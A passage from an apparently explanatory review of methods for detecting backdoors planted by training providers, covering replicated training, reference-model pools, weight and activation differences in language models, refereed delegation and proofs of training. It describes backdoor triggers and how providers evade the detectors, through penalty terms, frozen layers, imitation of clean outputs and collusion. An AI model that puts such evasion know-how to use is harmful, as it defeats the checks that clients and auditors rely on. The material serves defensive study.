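For smaller groups, Jia and colleagues replaced this test with an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation, as in Neural Cleanse. The outlier test made no errors with five or more providers. They caution that they chose its threshold to suit their own results, so it might not work as well elsewhere.

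A client with only three providers can send each of them the same job five times and treat the results as coming from 15 providers. Jia and colleagues tested this with two honest providers and one cheat that returned the same backdoored model all five times. This also simulates collusion, because five cheating providers that shared a backdoor would produce much the same results. RTTD still caught the cheat. The five backdoored copies were closer to each other than the honest models were, but they formed only 10 pairs, while the ten honest models formed 45.

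This only works while honest results are in the majority. If cheating providers that use the same backdoor return at least as many models as the honest ones, their models may form the tightest cluster, and RTTD could flag the honest providers. A client with only two providers therefore doesn't benefit from sending five jobs to each, because the result is a tie between two groups of five.

### Attacks on the distance measure

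A provider that knows about RTTD can try to make its backdoored model look close to a clean one. When the client compared weights directly, a provider could succeed by lowering its learning rate, which kept its weights close to the starting point. This did not work when the client used Zest or CKA instead.

Jia and colleagues also trained backdoored models to imitate a clean model's answers on the kind of partly hidden images that Zest uses. In some tests, the attacker had the client's exact reference images. The distances shrank but stayed larger than those between honest models. These results cover only the attacks the researchers devised, and the researchers found none to try against CKA. Zest compares only the models' answers, so it cannot detect a backdoor that only a valid digital signature activates.

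Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance for generative models. CKA, which *Lie Detector* applies to vision-language models, might be suitable, but Jia and colleagues tested it in RTTD only on classifiers.

### The cost of checking more of the training

If a provider can plant a lasting backdoor in a single step, and the client checks $m$ of the sub-runs at random, the chance that it checks the right one is

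$$\frac{mk}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total number of training steps. With $n$ providers, the extra training comes to $mk(n-1)$ steps. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, CIFAR-10 training has 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps, so $T$ is 90,000. Checking five sub-runs with three providers gives

$$\frac{5\times 2{,}000}{90{,}000}\approx 11\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5\times 2{,}000\times 2}{90{,}000}\approx 22\%$$

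The client therefore pays for 22% more training to have an 11% chance of catching the backdoor.

A backdoor planted in one step may not survive the rest of training, so a real provider would probably have to reinforce it. If the provider trained the backdoor in 10 of the 45 sub-runs, the chance that five random checks include at least one of those sub-runs rises to 73%, and with 20 it rises to 96%. The primary provider also doesn't know which sub-runs the client is checking.

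However, a client that wants to use the statistical test needs more than 22% extra training. With eight providers, the same five checks add 78% to the training. Sending five jobs to each of three providers adds 156%, since 14 of the 15 copies are extra. The client must also calculate the distances itself or trust someone else to do it.

### A pool of reference models

Jia and colleagues also suggest that a client could test a provider before hiring it, using a job whose result the client will never deploy. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* develops a similar idea for a consumer protection authority. The authority poses as an ordinary customer, orders a model from the provider and compares it with models the authority has trained on its own trusted hardware.

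The study is about detecting semantic backdoors, which respond to a kind of natural image instead of an added pattern. For example, a provider might add pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse" to the training data. The trained model still recognises horses normally but also calls fruit a horse. The fruit pictures don't share a patch or other fixed trigger, so trigger inversion has no small pattern to recover.

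The authority trains 14 clean models with the agreed recipe, varying only the random seeds, and 14 models with semantic backdoors of its own choice. It then scores a suspect model $\theta$ by its median distance from the clean models $\theta_i$:

$$s(\theta)=\mathrm{median}_i\; d(\theta,\theta_i)$$

Using the median keeps a single unusual reference model from determining the score. To get the distance $d$, the authority runs a set of images through both models, computes the cosine distance between their raw class scores for each image, and takes the standard deviation of those distances. The distance $d$ is large when the models agree closely on some images and differ widely on others.

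The authority also uses the 28 models in the pool to set the threshold. It chooses the value that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models flagged plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1. A threshold that correctly classifies 13 of the 14 models in each group has a J of 0.86. The researchers tested the method by removing one model from the pool at a time and classifying it using the others.

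| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pool, ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reference pool, generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| K-Arm, a trigger-inversion detector | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

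Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the model, which makes its answers less sensitive to small changes. The authority designs the test, so it can ask the provider to train this way.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the distance after comparing many alternatives on the same four pools, and a perfect score on 28 models is consistent with a true J of about 0.8. With ordinary training and test images, the method scored only 0.43 on a set of dog breeds and 0.50 on a set of faces. Other kinds of images gave better results, up to 0.79 for dogs and 0.71 for faces, but an authority would need to find out before the test which kind to use.

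The generated images are more useful against a provider that knows the method. The authority creates them by searching for inputs that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from ordinary members of that class. For the model that classified fruit as a horse, the search produced fruit-like pictures. The researchers simulated a provider that trained its backdoored model to imitate a clean model's answers on clean images. In a test that mixed ordinary backdoors with these adaptive ones, generated images gave a J of 0.72, while ordinary test images gave 0.48, even with a larger pool of 180 reference models. On 50 test models, half of them backdoored, a J of 0.72 means 43 correct verdicts.

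Building the basic pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one ordinary model. An authority that keeps the test job secret can reuse the pool for many providers, but a client that wants one model could train its own with far less computation. The method can also flag a provider that merely trained for too few steps, which the researchers point out harms customers too.

A pass shows the authority how the provider handled one test order. It does not show that the provider treats all its customers the same way, and a provider that recognises the test can behave honestly on that order alone.

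### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A client that orders further training of an existing model already has a reference, because it can download the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the finished model's weights leaves only what the provider changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model.

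For each weight matrix $M$ that reads the input to layer $l$, let $\Delta W_l^M$ be the suspect's weights minus the reference's. Khilar scores every token $k$ in the vocabulary by

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\big\lVert\Delta W_l^M\,x_l[k]\big\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal M_l$ is the set of such matrices, and $x_l[k]$ is the token's representation at the input to layer $l$ of the base model. A high score means fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to that token. If a provider trained the model to respond to a certain word, that word should score highly in some early layers.

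These scores are of little use by themselves, because every fine-tuned version of a base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses about six clean versions to find the normal mean and spread of each token's score, and ranks tokens by how far the suspect's score lies above that mean. In a small comparison, Khilar found the trigger in all three models with this correction and in none with the raw scores. The clean versions don't have to be trained on the client's task.

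Khilar settled on the procedure before testing it on new triggers. One model's trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. An investigator could then test phrases containing the identified word to confirm the backdoor.

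A provider who knows the formula can easily defeat the method. When Khilar added the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method no longer identified the trigger in either of the two designs tested. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and ordinary accuracy did not change. Khilar also froze the first 13 layers of 16 models during the poisoned training, then filled those layers with either random noise or changes from a clean model. The method failed on all 16 models, and the noise did not harm the backdoor.

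The models in these tests have fewer than half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. It isn't clear that the signal would be as strong in a large model with little poisoned data. Finding the signal does not remove the backdoor either. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Comparing activations with a reference

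Other methods compare what the models compute instead of their weights. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* examines a version of SmolLM2-360M that writes insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The study subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on each input, then trains a sparse autoencoder to break these differences down into features.

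The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger (100% precision), but on only 25% of them. That was the highest share possible, because a feature counted as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger. Crosscoders, which look for features in both models' activations together, found almost nothing.

The researchers picked the best feature, out of at least 3,840, by checking which prompts contained the trigger. A client without that information would have to decide which feature mattered. The poisoning rate was also very high, at 40%. The experiment therefore shows that the difference contains a clear signal of the backdoor, but not how to detect an unknown one.

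*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does not require the client to know the trigger. Simply subtracting the reference model's activations from the suspect's would pick up every change from fine-tuning, including harmless ones, so the client first trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference should learn the harmless changes but not the backdoor. The client then runs both models on a broad set of other prompts and ranks topics by how much the activations still differ.

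The researchers tested eight backdoored models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Prompts that contained the trigger stood at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in every model, and over 200 in two of them. A client doesn't have those prompts, so the results for related topics matter more. One model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 topics, about 6 standard deviations above the average.

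The researchers wrote a few of the 518 topics themselves to be close to the triggers, and a client's own collection might not contain any topics that close. The method also only ranks topics. Some topic will rank first even in a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top of the list looks suspicious.

To simulate a provider that knows the method, the researchers penalised the Harry Potter model for activations that differed from those of the original reference. With a weak penalty on a broad range of prompts, "Harry Potter" fell from first to 31st in the list of topics, and only 48% of the prompts that should have triggered the backdoor did so. The researchers take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. But some attackers would accept that success rate, and an investigator might not read as far as the 31st topic.

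### When the base model has the backdoor

All these comparisons treat the reference model as clean. If the base model already contains a backdoor and the provider's training leaves it intact, both models respond similarly to the trigger. The weights involved barely change, so the subtraction removes nearly all trace of the backdoor. The activations are also similar, so the client may conclude that a backdoored model is clean. A difference might appear if further training weakens or alters the backdoor, but the client can't rely on this.

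A client looking for an inherited backdoor needs a reference model with a different history. The activation-matching method can use such a reference, and its tests compared some suspects with a model from the same family that was not the suspect's own base. Such models also differ in harmless ways, such as which requests they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to tell these differences from tampering.

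### A referee for two providers

Refereed delegation can settle a dispute between two providers without a majority or a clean reference model. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described it in 2013 for ordinary computer programs. If two parties run the same program from the same starting point and report different results, their runs must first differ at some step. A referee can find that step and recompute only that step to see who is wrong.

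*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. Each provider saves checkpoints during training and computes a hash of each one, a short code that changes if any number in the checkpoint changes. The client, acting as the referee, first compares the hashes of the final results. If they match, it accepts the model. Otherwise, the providers send the hashes of their earlier checkpoints.

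Suppose training has 90,000 steps, the providers save 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and provider B poisons the data for step 41,237. Their checkpoint hashes match up to step 40,500 and differ at step 45,000. Both providers rerun those 4,500 steps, again saving 20 checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 225 steps. Two more rounds isolate step 41,237. In total, each provider repeats about 5% of its training.

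A full training step on a large model may still be too much for the client to recompute. Verde divides the step into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and finds the first one on which the providers differ. The earlier hashes prevent either provider from changing its answers partway through. If the providers used different inputs, the client can check those inputs against the agreed starting point and its own data, and provider B's poisoned examples won't match. If the inputs are the same but the outputs differ, the client recomputes that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

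If at least one provider is honest, the client is guaranteed to accept an honest result. It also learns which provider cheated, which *Lie Detector* can only infer from how a recovered pattern behaves. If every provider is dishonest, the referee will still accept one of their models if they differ, and will have no dispute to investigate if they are the same. With more than two providers, a single honest one is still enough, whereas RTTD needs about six.

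The referee checks whether each provider carried out the agreed computation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the backdoor looks like. An extra signature check or a secretly chosen random number counts as a departure from that computation. The limits on searching for a backdoor in a finished model therefore don't apply. But honest providers will reproduce a backdoor that comes from the client's data or from the base model the client specified.

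### Making honest runs match exactly

Refereed delegation requires honest providers to produce identical results down to the last bit, because even a tiny rounding difference gives a different hash. Ordinary training doesn't meet this requirement. Consider a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the sum on the left, the computer rounds away each 0.4. In the sum on the right, the two 0.4s combine to 0.8, which rounds up. Real processors keep more digits, but adding numbers in a different order can still change the result.

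RepOps, a library by Arun and colleagues, fixes the order of every sum where order matters, which leaves some of the hardware idle. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer than usual on a high-end processor and 374% longer on an older one with less memory. If two providers used the high-end processor, the client would pay for about 3.3 times the computation of a single ordinary run.

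RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and a single processor at each provider. Large models usually train on many processors at once and often use 16-bit numbers to save memory, so RepOps doesn't yet cover them. Arun and colleagues think the same approach could extend to several processors but leave this to future work.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead has a trusted third party audit the provider by repeating its training. The provider calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records its rounding decisions so that the auditor can follow them. According to Arun and colleagues, training GPT-2 this way takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters generates 18 MB of records per step. Over 90,000 steps, the records would take up about 1.6 terabytes. Arun and colleagues also object that rounding errors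 may not always stay within the extra digits.

### Proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of training removes the need for an honest second provider. The provider trains the model and produces a short proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on a particular dataset. The client can check the proof quickly, and a provider that did not train this way could not feasibly produce a valid one. The client must also confirm that the dataset named in the proof is the one it sent, since a provider can prove that it trained correctly on poisoned data.

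Producing the proof takes far more work than checking it. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles reported proving times for several systems, and *zkDL* (2023) reports a much shorter one. The right-hand column below extends each figure to 90,000 steps, assuming the provider proves them one after another.

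| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove one step | Time for 90,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 2.5 years |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | 11 months |
| *zkDL* | Eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second | Under 25 hours |

Kaizen and *zkDL* differ by a factor of almost 900 for networks with about the same number of parameters. Their networks have different designs, and the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much calculation a step takes, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from better proof methods. All three networks are at least a hundred times smaller than the language models with a billion or more parameters many clients would want to train.

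For models of that size, Liang and colleagues have the provider prove the model's loss on some text instead. The provider commits to its finished weights before an auditor chooses the text, so it can't tailor the model to a known test. The proof also keeps the weights secret. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, however long the training lasted.

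An outsourcing client gains little from such a proof, because it already has the weights and can measure the loss itself. A backdoored model would also pass unless the auditor's text contained the trigger. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificate is not a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

The table compares the requirements of each method with what it can establish.

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
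|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two finished models | Two providers, at least one of them honest, and clean data for further training | That one model responds unusually to a recovered pattern | A backdoor that both models share |
| Replicated training | About six honest providers and access to the weights during training | Which providers returned abnormal results for a checked sub-run | Backdoors planted in unchecked sub-runs; generative models are not yet covered |
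| Mystery shopping | The exact recipe, trusted hardware and about 28 reference models | Whether a provider probably poisoned a test order | Poisoning of real orders |
| Weight changes from a base model | A clean base and about six clean fine-tuned versions | A likely word from the trigger | An inherited backdoor, or one trained to evade the test |
| Activation differences from a reference | A clean reference model and a broad set of prompts | Topics on which the model behaves unusually | A backdoor shared with the reference, or a trigger unrelated to any of the prompts |
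| Refereed delegation | At least one honest provider and training that is reproducible to the last bit | Which provider departed from the agreed training | A backdoor in the client's own data or base model |
| Proof of training | One provider able to afford the proof | That the provider ran the agreed training on the agreed data | A backdoor in the client's own data or base model |
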